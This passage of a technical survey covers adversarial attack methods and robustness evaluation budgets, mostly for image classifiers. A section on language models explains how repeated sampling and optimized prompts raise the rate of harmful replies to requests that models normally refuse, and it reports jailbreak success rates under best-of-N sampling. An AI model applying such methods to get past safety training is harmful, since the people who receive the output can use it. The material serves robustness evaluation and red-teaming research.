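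On MNIST, the five untargeted runs did better than the targeted version on six of nine networks, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and worse on two. The linearity argument predicts this result. Croce and Hein included the targeted version in AutoAttack anyway, because another attack in the set does better on MNIST. Evaluators still use it, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

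### Large steps first, then back to the best point

Both sides of that comparison used Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same study and which reuses information within a single run. Each move combines three quarters of a new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move, and the attack stores the image with the highest loss so far. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, which is 16 for the usual CIFAR-10 limit. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the highest-loss image if its recent progress meets either of two conditions.

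In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The conditions are:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. For the first 22 steps, this means 16 or fewer.
- The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size at that checkpoint.

A low share of successful steps suggests that the steps are too long and keep jumping over a peak. The condition on the highest loss catches cycles that the share can miss. If the loss creeps up for four steps, drops back on the fifth, and repeats this indefinitely, 80% of the steps raise the loss, but the highest loss stops improving. The requirement about the previous checkpoint gives a newly halved step size one full period before the condition on the highest loss can halve it again.

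This procedure provides some of the benefit of restarts. With a step of 16, a colour value can cross most of its allowed range in one move, so the run soon visits widely separated parts of the ball. These early images act as trial starting points. Auto-PGD keeps the best one and refines it with smaller steps, whereas independent restarts would do a full run from every trial point.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks, using the same number of steps. With the margin loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 37 networks. Average robust accuracy was 49.46% under Auto-PGD and 50.42% under the version of PGD that most often did best. Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a step size of 2ε throughout the run worked better.

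The checkpoints are percentages of the planned number of steps, so the attack explores for longer when more steps are planned. In a 1,000-step run, the loss rises more slowly at first than in a 100-step run but ends higher. A 100-step run stopped after 40 steps is therefore a weaker attack than a run planned for 40 steps.

However, Auto-PGD rarely changes which wrong class it moves toward. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) recorded the strongest wrong class at every step of Auto-PGD's runs on CIFAR-10 networks, and that class changed at least once on only 1.36% of the images. Auto-PGD's large steps explore many perturbed images, but nearly all of them lie in the direction of the same wrong class. This helps to explain why nine targeted Auto-PGD runs beat five untargeted ones.

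### Changing direction within a run

Other attacks vary the steps themselves. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) draw a separate random step size for every colour value at every step. If ordinary PGD would move each value by $a$, WITCHcraft moves it by a random amount between 0 and $2a$ in the direction given by the gradient, so the average movement is the same. This is meant to stop a run from settling into a cycle. If the loss is highest when a colour value is 101, PGD with a step of 2 can jump between 100 and 102 forever, while random steps will sometimes land close to 101.

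Their test used Mądry's CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Maximum steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 20 | 47.04% |
| WITCHcraft, one run | 20 | 45.92% |
| PGD, one run | 100 | 45.29% |
| WITCHcraft, one run | 100 | 45.20% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 200 | 45.21% |

One short WITCHcraft run achieved about three fifths of the gain from nine extra PGD runs, with a tenth of the total steps. With 100 steps, its lead over PGD shrank to nine images in 10,000. A single longer PGD run also gave much of the benefit of the ten restarts with half the steps, so on this network the random steps mainly make up for a run that is too short. The lead held up better on MNIST, where it was 0.84 points after 100 steps and 0.91 after 500. Part of the lead comes from a poor choice of step size for PGD, since Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the fixed step improved PGD as well.

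Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos vary the loss within a run (*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2022). Cross-entropy, the margin loss and the logit ratio each do poorly on some networks, and switching between losses makes the result depend less on any one of them. With 100 steps and no restarts, alternation beat the single-loss versions on all 25 networks they tested. The images visited during a run were also further apart than with a single loss.

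Yamamura and colleagues change the direction of each step by borrowing from the conjugate gradient method, a classical technique for solving systems of equations. Their *Auto Conjugate Gradient* attack (ACG) keeps Auto-PGD's step-size rule but steps along

$$s^{k} = g^{k} + \beta^{k} s^{k-1},$$

where $g^k$ is the current gradient, $s^{k-1}$ the previous direction, and $\beta^k$ a weight that depends on how much the gradient has just changed. On the same CIFAR-10 images, the strongest wrong class changed at least once in 42.47% of ACG's runs, with an average of 2.14 changes per run.

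They compared the two attacks on 64 networks from RobustBench. On 63 of them, five runs of ACG fooled the network on more images than five runs of Auto-PGD, though usually by less than a percentage point. On about three quarters of the networks, a single ACG run did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs. That single run starts at the centre of the permitted region, so the gain doesn't depend on random numbers. When ACG succeeded on an image where Auto-PGD had failed, it was attacking a different class 96% of the time.

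The variety matters most at the beginning of a run. On the network where conjugate directions helped most, Yamamura and colleagues used them only until the step size was first halved, then switched to ordinary gradients. The attack succeeded on 55.77% of images, the same as with conjugate directions throughout. With the order reversed, it succeeded on 50.85%, only slightly better than plain Auto-PGD's 49.67%. The large early steps, like the starting point, seem to determine which local maximum the later steps climb toward.

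Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) extended this idea in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. The weight $\beta$ in ACG sometimes reaches about 500, which makes the new direction almost the same as the old one. They shrink $\beta$ when this happens and keep the large steps for at least 43% of the run instead of 22%. The revised attack beat both Auto-PGD and ACG on more than 90% of 30 networks, by roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points over Auto-PGD and 0.1 to 0.4 points over ACG. It was most consistent on ImageNet, where it won on every network.

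### Learning from other images

All of these attacks treat each image separately. *Adaptive Auto Attack*, by Liu and colleagues, uses successes on some images to choose starting points for others. It learns favourable weights from its first run, relying on a bias that Liu and colleagues found in the random weights of ODI's successful runs. They found no such regularity in the pixels, which makes sense because a useful change to one photograph has little to do with another photograph.

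The attack adds up the weights from all successful first runs, class by class, and keeps only the sign of each total. In each later run, the correct class gets a random weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if its sign is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive. One other class, chosen at random, gets −0.8 or 0.8 according to its sign. The remaining classes get random weights between −1 and 1, which keeps the starts varied.

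Liu and colleagues also use the loss to decide which images get more runs. They first attacked five networks with 2,000 steps per image to find out which images could be misclassified. After 100 steps, these images already ranked in the top 60% by margin loss, and later in the top 5%. Their attack therefore ranks the images before every run and drops those with the lowest loss. It drops none at first, and the discard rate rises by ten percentage points per run until it reaches 90%. The remaining images get longer runs, up to 50 steps instead of 25. A dropped image counts as correctly classified, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the attack may drop a vulnerable image because its earlier runs all reached low local maxima of the loss.

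On all 47 networks tested, the attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average, with roughly a fifth of the gradient evaluations. The learned directions account for only part of this improvement. On the feature scattering network, with 500 steps per image, accuracy was 38.56% with ODI, 37.92% with learned directions, and 36.75% with learned directions and discarding. On three other networks, the learned directions lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.15 points compared with ODI, and discarding lowered it by about as much again.

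Three of the studies above use the same CIFAR-10 network, which allows a rough comparison. Its developers trained it to keep images as far as possible from the decision boundary, and ACG's gain over Auto-PGD was largest on this network. It is therefore an unusually hard case for uniform starts.

| Attack | Runs × steps | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, margin loss | 5 × 100 | 50.33% | Yamamura and colleagues |
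| PGD, uniform starts | 4 × 25 | 47.78% | Liu and colleagues |
| ACG | 1 × 100 | 46.60% | Yamamura and colleagues |
| ACG | 5 × 100 | 44.23% | Yamamura and colleagues |
| PGD, ODI starts | 4 × 25 | 42.42% | Liu and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD, one wrong class per run | 9 × 100 | 41.74% | Croce and Hein |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | varies | 41.27% | Liu and colleagues |

The studies used different step schedules, which probably explains why four short PGD runs did better than five long Auto-PGD runs. But the gaps between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be explained by such differences. The three strongest attacks all steer their runs toward particular classes, and ODI came within 1.2 points of the best result in only about 100 steps.

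### Restarts that look for a smaller change

When an attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model, a later run can improve on a successful one by finding a smaller change. FAB starts each later run at a point half as far from the original image as the closest misclassified image found so far. Within a run, whenever FAB reaches a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues from there, so it follows the decision boundary inward.

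Croce and Hein tested FAB on six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at five perturbation limits per norm. The table gives the average robust accuracy over these 30 cases.

| Norm | PGD, 100 runs | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.07% | 46.18% | 45.47% |
| ℓ2 | 44.94% | 36.41% | 35.57% |
| ℓ1 | 49.51% | 33.26% | 29.46% |

Ninety extra runs of FAB lowered the average by less than a point under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but by 3.8 points under ℓ1. Much of FAB's lead over PGD under ℓ1 and ℓ2 comes from an MNIST network with masked gradients, on which PGD fails badly.

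FAB has less need of random starts to find the right class because it targets the class whose boundary seems nearest, rather than the one with the highest wrong logit. It estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the class's logit gap by the size of that gap's gradient. In the invented three-class model, class 1 is 0.2 behind the correct class with a slope of 0.1, so its boundary is 2 away, outside the permitted interval. Class 2 is 1.4 behind with a slope of 1.5, so its boundary is only 0.93 away. FAB therefore moves toward class 2 from the original image and finds the error in its first run.

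Results on real networks are similar. Croce and Hein compared attacking nine targets with using five random restarts. The targeted version of FAB did better on 29 of the 32 networks outside MNIST where they could run both, but the median gain was only about 0.3 points, compared with 2.5 for Auto-PGD. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves FAB out of its evaluation because the attack was much weaker than the others on the models there.

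The minimum-distance attack in *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) makes 1, 10 or 100 independent runs from uniform starts, then continues for another 500 steps from the smallest successful change found.

The winning entry in a 2025 contest combined several of these ideas. Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, attacked a classifier that sorts simulated particle collisions into two types, each collision described by 87 numbers. The score rewarded fooling the classifier on as many of the 5,000 examples as possible with the smallest ℓ1 change. Their attack ran 20 searches side by side on every example, for 150 rounds. In each round, the 20 starting points were:

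- the original example;
- the best result so far;
- eight random points on the line between the original and the best result;
- ten random points on lines from the original to examples of the opposite class.

After each round, each search had a 50% chance of continuing from its current point instead of starting from a new one. Each search's step size was also random, within a range that halved every five rounds.

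A single search of 50,000 steps scored 0.934 out of 1. One round of the mixed starts took 55,000 steps and scored 0.956, and all 150 rounds scored 0.9756. The attack fooled the classifier on every example within a few rounds, so the later gains came entirely from making smaller changes to the inputs. The single search also used a different step schedule, so the test does not isolate the effect of the starting points. Stefanopoulos and Voskou report that the lines toward the opposite class helped with the hardest examples, where the local gradient was a poor guide. A point far enough along such a line is certain to change the label, so the search has a useful direction even without a gradient.

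## Starting points when the attacker sees only outputs or attacks text

Most of the attacks described so far follow the model's gradient, and a uniform random start is much less useful without it. An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns almost nothing at a random point of the perturbation ball, because the label there is nearly always correct. An attacker who sees the scores can begin at such a point, but a patterned start takes fewer queries (a *query* is one submission of an input to the model). Attacks on text can't draw a random start this way, because text has no perturbation ball.

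### Starting from an error

Unlike PGD, label-only attacks start from an image that the model already labels differently from the original. This image is usually far outside the ball, and the attack moves it toward the original until it lies inside. The attacker can get the starting image by adding heavy noise to the original, by shifting all its colour values by the same large amount, or by using a photograph of another class.

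Let $F$ be the model's label, $x$ the original image, $y$ its correct class and $d$ a direction. The distance to an error in that direction is

$$g(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : F(x + r\,d) \neq y \,\}.$$

The attacker estimates the distance to the decision boundary along a given direction by repeated halving. Suppose the model is right at distance $r = 0$ and wrong at $r = 1$. The attacker tests 0.5, then 0.25 if the model was wrong there or 0.75 if it was right, and so on. Eight queries locate the boundary within an interval of length 1/256. The attacker then changes the direction and keeps each change that shortens the distance, until the distance falls below ε or the queries run out.

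*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compares several starting directions and proposes a new one, which the attacker builds from the original image without querying the model. The attacker splits the image into small blocks and, as in JPEG compression, describes each block as a mixture of patterns ranging from smooth to finely striped. The attacker then measures how much the amount of each pattern varies from block to block, draws random amounts of each pattern with the same variance, converts the result back to pixels, and keeps only the sign of each change.

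The table gives the average distance to an error on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how often an attack on a vision transformer succeeded within 500 queries, for two methods of refining the direction.

| First direction | Distance (ℓ∞) | Success, older refinement | Success, newer refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
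| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| Image of another class | 0.362 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Same shift everywhere | 0.354 or 0.518 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Blocks of alternating sign | 0.108 | 63.5% | 82.5% |
| Random coloured square | 0.091 | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| Frequency-based | 0.078 | 75.5% | 85.5% |

The usual limit in these tests is 0.05. An attack that starts from uniform noise has to shrink its change more than sixfold to meet it, while the frequency-based start is already within a factor of 1.6 of the limit. Two earlier attacks begin with the same shift everywhere, but the paper lists different distances for them, so the distances probably depend on how each attack searches along the line as well as on the direction.

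A short distance doesn't guarantee an easier search. The older method divides the colour values into halves, quarters and ever smaller groups, regardless of the starting pattern, and tries flipping the signs in each group. The frequency-based start did no better than the uniform shift with this method, and did much worse on an adversarially trained network, at 28.5% against 45.0%. The newer method forms its groups from stretches of equal sign in the starting pattern. It raised the frequency-based start to 47.0% on that network but left the uniform shift at 45.0%, since a constant pattern has no separate stretches to exploit. With only 200 images, a two-point gap between starts means little.

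A good start helps most when the attacker can make few queries. On ResNet-50, the new attack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the strongest earlier method. Within 5,000 queries both succeeded on every image, but the new attack needed a median of 39 queries and ADBA needed 102. The new attack's results reflect both its new start and its new refinement.

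### Why patterned directions reach errors sooner

The paper's theoretical argument concerns alignment, which is the product of the starting sign and the gradient's sign, averaged over all colour values. It is 1 if every sign agrees and 0 if half of them do. If the start and the gradient at a given value are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected product of their signs is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 gives an alignment of about 0.064. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values, the alignment of a random sign pattern is typically 0.0026 in size, about 25 times smaller.

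In the theorem, γ is the average of these expected products over the image, and a normally distributed stand-in replaces the true gradient with a transfer error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sur}}$. The expected alignment is then at least $\gamma - \varepsilon_{\text{sur}}$, which is positive if γ exceeds the error. For symmetric noise, the expected alignment is zero.

However, the theorem assumes the correlation. The frequency-based start is also zero-mean noise drawn without reference to the model, so every pattern should be as likely as its opposite, and the expected alignment with any fixed gradient should be zero too. Matching the frequencies can make large alignments more common, but it does so equally for positive and negative ones. The evidence for the match is also uneven. In the brightness channel, the correlation between the model's sensitivity to each frequency and that frequency's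 variation in ordinary images was 0.81 for a vision transformer but 0.03 for ResNet-50, the network on which the paper measured the distances.

A simpler explanation follows from the cancellation argument for uniform starts. If a start has the same sign throughout a block of 64 values, and the gradient also keeps one sign there, the 64 effects add up instead of cancelling, and the typical change in the output is √64 = 8 times as large as with independent noise. Real gradients are less regular, so the gain is smaller. Alternating blocks and random squares give distances close to those of the frequency-based start without using frequency statistics, which supports this explanation.

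Redrawing independent noise until a good pattern turns up is impractical. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker would need nearly 50 million draws for an even chance of finding a random sign pattern with an alignment of 0.1, and would need queries to test each one.

### Borrowing gradients from other models

Random draws matter again when an attack refines its start. The *Boundary Attack* begins from a misclassified image and proposes a step of Gaussian noise at every move, and most of that noise cancels out as well. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, a later version of their ODI paper, replaced the noise with *output-diversified sampling*. Like ODI, it pushes the logits in a random direction, but it takes the gradients from *substitute models*, networks that the attacker already has. With random class weights $w$ and the substitute's logits $h(x)$, each proposed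 direction is

$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\big(w \cdot h(x)\big)}{\lVert \nabla_x (w \cdot h(x)) \rVert_2}.$$

The starting image doesn't change, only the directions that the attack explores from it.

Drawing samples through a substitute model works only if directions that change the substitute's logits also change those of the attacked model. Tashiro and colleagues tested this with two ImageNet networks of different designs. The average distance between the attacked model's outputs was 0.79 for samples drawn through the substitute and 0.07 for Gaussian noise. Substitutes with random, untrained weights did not produce such varied outputs.

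They then attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the change after a given number of queries. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT were the strongest label-only attacks at the time.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, Gaussian steps | 45.07 | 11.46 | 4.30 |
| Boundary Attack, four substitutes | 7.57 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
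| Boundary Attack, substitutes trained on other classes | 11.27 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.86 | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Sign-OPT | 21.73 | 3.98 | 2.01 |

The comparison with HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT is uneven because they used no substitutes. The comparison between the two versions of the Boundary Attack is fairer, and it shows the median change shrinking by a factor of 7.5 at 10,000 queries. Even substitutes trained without the relevant classes reduced it by a factor of more than four.

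The random weights seem to help beyond what the borrowed gradients provide. In a test with access to scores, Tashiro and colleagues compared their method with one that uses the gradient of the substitute's loss to estimate the target's gradient. Both methods used the same single substitute and succeeded on every image, but the one with random output directions needed 133 queries on average, compared with 211 for the other.

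### Stripes, squares and no gradients at all

The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's scores and needs no substitute model. Its ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, it adds either +ε or −ε at random, so every colour value begins at the edge of its permitted range unless clipping to valid pixel values prevents this. The ℓ2 version starts with a five-by-five grid of square tiles, scaled so that the whole change has size ε.

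At each step the attack picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps the new image only if the margin loss has risen. Under the default ℓ∞ setting, the first squares on a 224 × 224 image are 50 pixels wide, and later squares are smaller, following a fixed schedule.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of the starting point alone on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Replacing a uniform random start with stripes lowered the average from 91 queries to 73 and the median from 26 to 11. When each step changed scattered pixels instead of squares, stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 but barely changed the average, which went from 393 to 401. The start mainly helps with easy images, while the hard images, which dominate the average, depend more on the steps. On VGG, another ordinary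 network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

AutoAttack includes one run of the Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein found that this run reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57% with either of two losses. All four attacks together reduced it to 88.50%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 88.25% with 50 Square Attack runs of 20,000 queries each. They used 200 times as many queries as AutoAttack's single run but fooled the model on only about 31 more images in 10,000. Gowal's group had needed 1,800 long PGD runs to reach a similar accuracy of 88.21%.

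The Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network it was much weaker than the targeted Auto-PGD, leaving 53.10% accuracy where the targeted Auto-PGD left 44.28%. The difference probably arises because the CIFAR-10 network is more linear.

The Square Attack's advantage over PGD is largest where gradients are masked, as they are in Mądry's MNIST network under ℓ2. At a limit of 2.5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that PGD left 69.2% accuracy after one run, 51.3% after 10 and 36.0% after 100, while one run of the Square Attack, with 10,000 queries, left 2.4%. On the logit-squeezing MNIST network, one run of the Square Attack left 2.6%, while 10,000 PGD runs left 5.0%. PGD did better on the CIFAR-10 version of that defence, where 100 runs left 1.7% and the Square Attack left 7.2%.

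### What varies between tries on text

Most attacks on language models try to get a harmful reply to a request that the model would normally refuse. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced, and most random replacements spoil the meaning, so the attacker has no small region around the request from which to draw a uniform random start. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) starts every attack from requests in published safety benchmarks, so the starting points are part of the test set.

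Some attacks edit a string of text, and between tries the attacker can change the initial string or the random seed that determines the edits. The same input can also produce different replies, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. A separate model, called the *judge*, usually decides whether a reply counts as harmful.

A harmful reply that appears once in a thousand tries is a real failure, unlike a randomized classifier's chance errors, because the person who receives it can use it.

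In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker misses by drawing only one reply. They ran an existing attack for 250 optimization steps on each of 100 harmful requests, then drew either one reply or 50. The models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and two have extra protection.

| Model | Success with 1 reply | Success with 50 replies |
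|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each request gets one reply, but less safe when each gets 50. The requests also differ in difficulty, as images do. If every request to Gemma had the same 20% chance of success per reply, 50 replies would succeed on practically all of them. Repetition alone accounts for part of the effect, since Llama 3.1 gave a harmful reply to 46% of requests within 50 replies and to 65% within 1,000 without any optimized text.

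### Predicting success at a thousand tries

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the differences between requests to predict how success grows. They assume that the success probability per try, $p$, follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over that distribution gives the share of requests on which $N$ tries have all failed:

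$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Ten times as many tries therefore multiply the remaining share by $10^{-\alpha}$.

They made 100 tries on each of 159 harmful requests, fitted the distribution, and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, estimating $p$ separately for each request and applying $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, gave an average error of 12.04 points. Its prediction for 1,000 tries is almost the same as the success rate measured at 100, because it predicts no success for a request that never succeeded in 100 tries and near-certain success for a request that succeeded even once.

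One of the harder cases was an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that makes random surface changes to the request. The simple method predicted a success rate of 77.2% and the fitted curve predicted 89.4%, while the measured rate was 92.6%. The same attack did worse than a trained prompt generator on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues also used 200 tries per request to predict how many tries it would take to reach 95% success. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

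The formula would not carry over directly to restarts on an image classifier. A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to exactly $p = 0$, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. A classifier may have many images that no start can turn into an error, and its success rate would then level off below 100%.

The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 1,000 tries produce at least one false success on 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful reply. The same attack on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 97.6% at 1,000 tries according to one judge and 88.0% according to another. Some of that gap may come from different standards of harm, but an evaluator who reports a rate at 1,000 tries should have people check the replies the judge flagged as harmful.

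### Matching the compute

More tries use more compute, so a fair comparison has to hold total compute fixed. Beyer and colleagues measure compute in arithmetic operations, and estimate two per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. A 256-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters then takes about 4 trillion operations, not counting the request, which the model processes only once for all the replies. When they compare models of different sizes, they divide the total by the number of parameters, so that a small model doesn't face a longer attack just because it takes less compute to run.

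In five published attacks, one optimization step takes as much compute as sampling 35 to 392 extra replies. For the attack in the table above, the figure is 92 replies, so its 250 steps take as much compute as 23,000 replies. Sampling 50 replies at the end instead of one adds about 0.2% to that. With total compute held equal, shifting some of it from optimization to sampling raised success by up to 37 points.

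*Risk Under Pressure* also counts operations, because the same attack's running time can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware and software. Its total includes the judge and any extra model that writes the attacker's prompts. The budget formula that Beyer and colleagues use leaves out the judge, which has to read every reply, so it probably understates the compute used for sampling somewhat. Even if judging doubled the compute per reply, an optimization step would still take as much compute as 17 to 196 replies.

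Beyer and colleagues also drew 50 replies from the prompts at each stage of optimization and compared them with 50 from the first prompt. One of the five attacks consistently produced better prompts as it went on, and another did so to a lesser extent. For the other three, much of the apparent progress may have come from the additional tries.

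## What restarts cost and how evaluators spend a budget

Compute is easier to measure for white-box attacks on image classifiers than for attacks on language models, because gradient evaluations take nearly all of the time. Each step of PGD needs one gradient evaluation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the model, while drawing a start or projecting onto the ball takes almost no time. Tashiro and colleagues measure compute by the total number of steps for this reason, and because a gradient evaluation takes about as long in one gradient-based attack as in another.

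### Counting gradient evaluations

An evaluator who attacks $n$ images with $R$ runs of $K$ steps each needs up to

$$n \times K \times R$$

gradient evaluations. The largest attack by Gowal and colleagues, on Mądry's MNIST network, made 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps on each of 10,000 images, which comes to 18 billion. The table puts some of the other attacks described so far on the same scale. The AutoAttack row counts one run of Auto-PGD, nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD and nine targeted runs of FAB. It leaves out the Square Attack, which adds up to 5,000 forward passes per image.

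| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradient evaluations per image | For 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the MNIST network | 1,000 × 1,800 | 1,800,000 | 18 billion |
| PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 1.8 billion |
| PGD with ODI, tuned for CIFAR-10 | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| AutoAttack without Square | 100 × 19 | 1,900 | 19 million |
| PGD with ODI, standard settings | 20 × 20 | 400 | 4 million |
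| Xie's probability-based attack | 100 × 1 | 100 | 1 million |

The tuned ODI attack needs one-sixtieth of the computation of 180 long PGD runs, although Tashiro and colleagues give the saving as 50-fold.

Melis and colleagues report that Auto-PGD took 74 seconds on one graphics card to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a large convolutional network, using 196 queries per image. They count each forward pass and each backward pass as one query, so a gradient evaluation is two queries and the attack ran about 1,300 gradient evaluations per second. At this speed, of the counts above, 1.8 billion gradient evaluations would take 16 days and 30 million would take a little over six hours.

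The conversion holds only for that network. Nearly the same number of queries took 20 seconds on a smaller convolutional network and 213 seconds on a vision transformer. Gradient evaluations are therefore a good unit for comparing attacks on the same model, but they don't predict well how long it will take to evaluate another.

### What dropping fooled images saves

Once a run has fooled the model on an image, further runs on that image can't change robust accuracy, so the evaluator can drop it. If the success probability per run is $p$, the expected number of runs before the image drops out, with a limit of $R$, is

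$$\frac{1-(1-p)^R}{p},$$

and an image with $p = 0$ takes all $R$. In the invented population of 1,000 images used earlier, 100 runs per image would be 100,000 runs without dropping and about 47,400 with it. Of these, 45,000 go to the 450 images that no start can turn into an error.

The saving is therefore small when the model is robust. Mądry's MNIST network still classified 88.21% of the images correctly after Gowal's attack, and each of those images needed the full 1.8 million gradient evaluations. Dropping the misclassified images could not have brought the total below 15.9 billion.

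Measurements of AutoAttack show the same dependence. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports its query counts on 30 defended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the average was 192 queries per image on a model with 0.0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on a model with 67.8%. Most of the other results lie close to the line between these two, which is roughly 190 queries plus 96 for each percentage point of robust accuracy. An image that withstands every attack takes nearly 10,000 queries, about fifty times as many as one that falls to the first attack. Better defences therefore take more queries to evaluate, and the rise in the best RobustBench score from 44% to 71% would by itself have raised AutoAttack's query count by about 60%.

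### Fewer images or fewer runs

Evaluators often save compute by attacking 1,000 test images instead of 10,000. This adds sampling error, but cutting the number of runs instead would bias the result, always making the model look better than it is.

In the invented population, the true limit of the restart curve is 45.0%. Suppose the evaluator can do 10,000 runs in total and ignores the savings from dropping images. One run on each of 10,000 images overstates robust accuracy by 9.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5 points from the choice of images. Ten runs on each of 1,000 images overstate it by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A hundred runs on each of 100 images overstate it by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 5 points. The middle option has the smallest typical error, about 3.3 points.

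The balance would shift with the spread of $p$, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance, and with the purpose of the evaluation. Someone comparing two attacks on the same images can use a small subset, because the choice of images affects both results in much the same way. A subset is riskier when comparing a new defence with a published figure, which probably comes from other images. Some effects are too small to measure well on a subset. Gowal's increase from 180 to 1,800 runs fooled the MNIST network on 28 more images out of 10,000, so the expected difference on a random subset of 1,000 would be about three.

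### Longer runs or more of them

With a fixed number of steps per image, more runs mean shorter runs. Let $p_K$ be the chance that a run of $K$ steps succeeds on a given image. Two runs of half the length do better than one full run if

$$1 - (1 - p_{K/2})^2 > p_K.$$

When the probabilities are small, two half-length runs are better than one full-length run roughly when halving the length cuts a run's chance of success by less than half. If a 100-step run succeeds 20% of the time and a 50-step run 15% of the time, two short runs succeed 28% of the time and are the better choice. If the 50-step run succeeds only 8% of the time, two of them succeed 15% of the time, and the single long run is better.

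An evaluator should lengthen the runs until each comes close to a local maximum of the loss, and use restarts after that. In the supplement to their million-image study, Xie and colleagues divided 100 steps per image among one, two or five runs of their attack and tested three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. A single run gave the lowest robust accuracy on all six. Accuracy was 0.01 to 0.08 points higher with two runs of 50 steps, and 0.23 to 0.46 points higher with five runs of 20 steps.

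These results apply to a very small budget and to an attack whose first quarter already serves as a search for a good start. With a much larger budget, longer runs barely changed the result on Hendrycks's CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, but 1,000 restarts lowered it by several points.

Gowal and colleagues say that the best way to divide a limited budget is unclear. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tuning the optimizer, loss and step size with one restart, then adding as many restarts as the compute allows. One reason for this order is that trying 20 combinations of settings takes 20 runs per image with one restart each, but 400 with 20 restarts each. A better setting also improves every later run. If tuning raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2, the attacker needs 14 runs instead of 29 for a 95% chance of success.

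They start tuning with the margin loss and Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each colour value by its recent gradients. The step size begins at 0.1 and drops tenfold after half of the steps and again after three quarters. The more common recipe uses cross-entropy and sign steps of about ε/10. It often gave reasonable results but was never the best choice on any dataset or model they had tested over the previous year.

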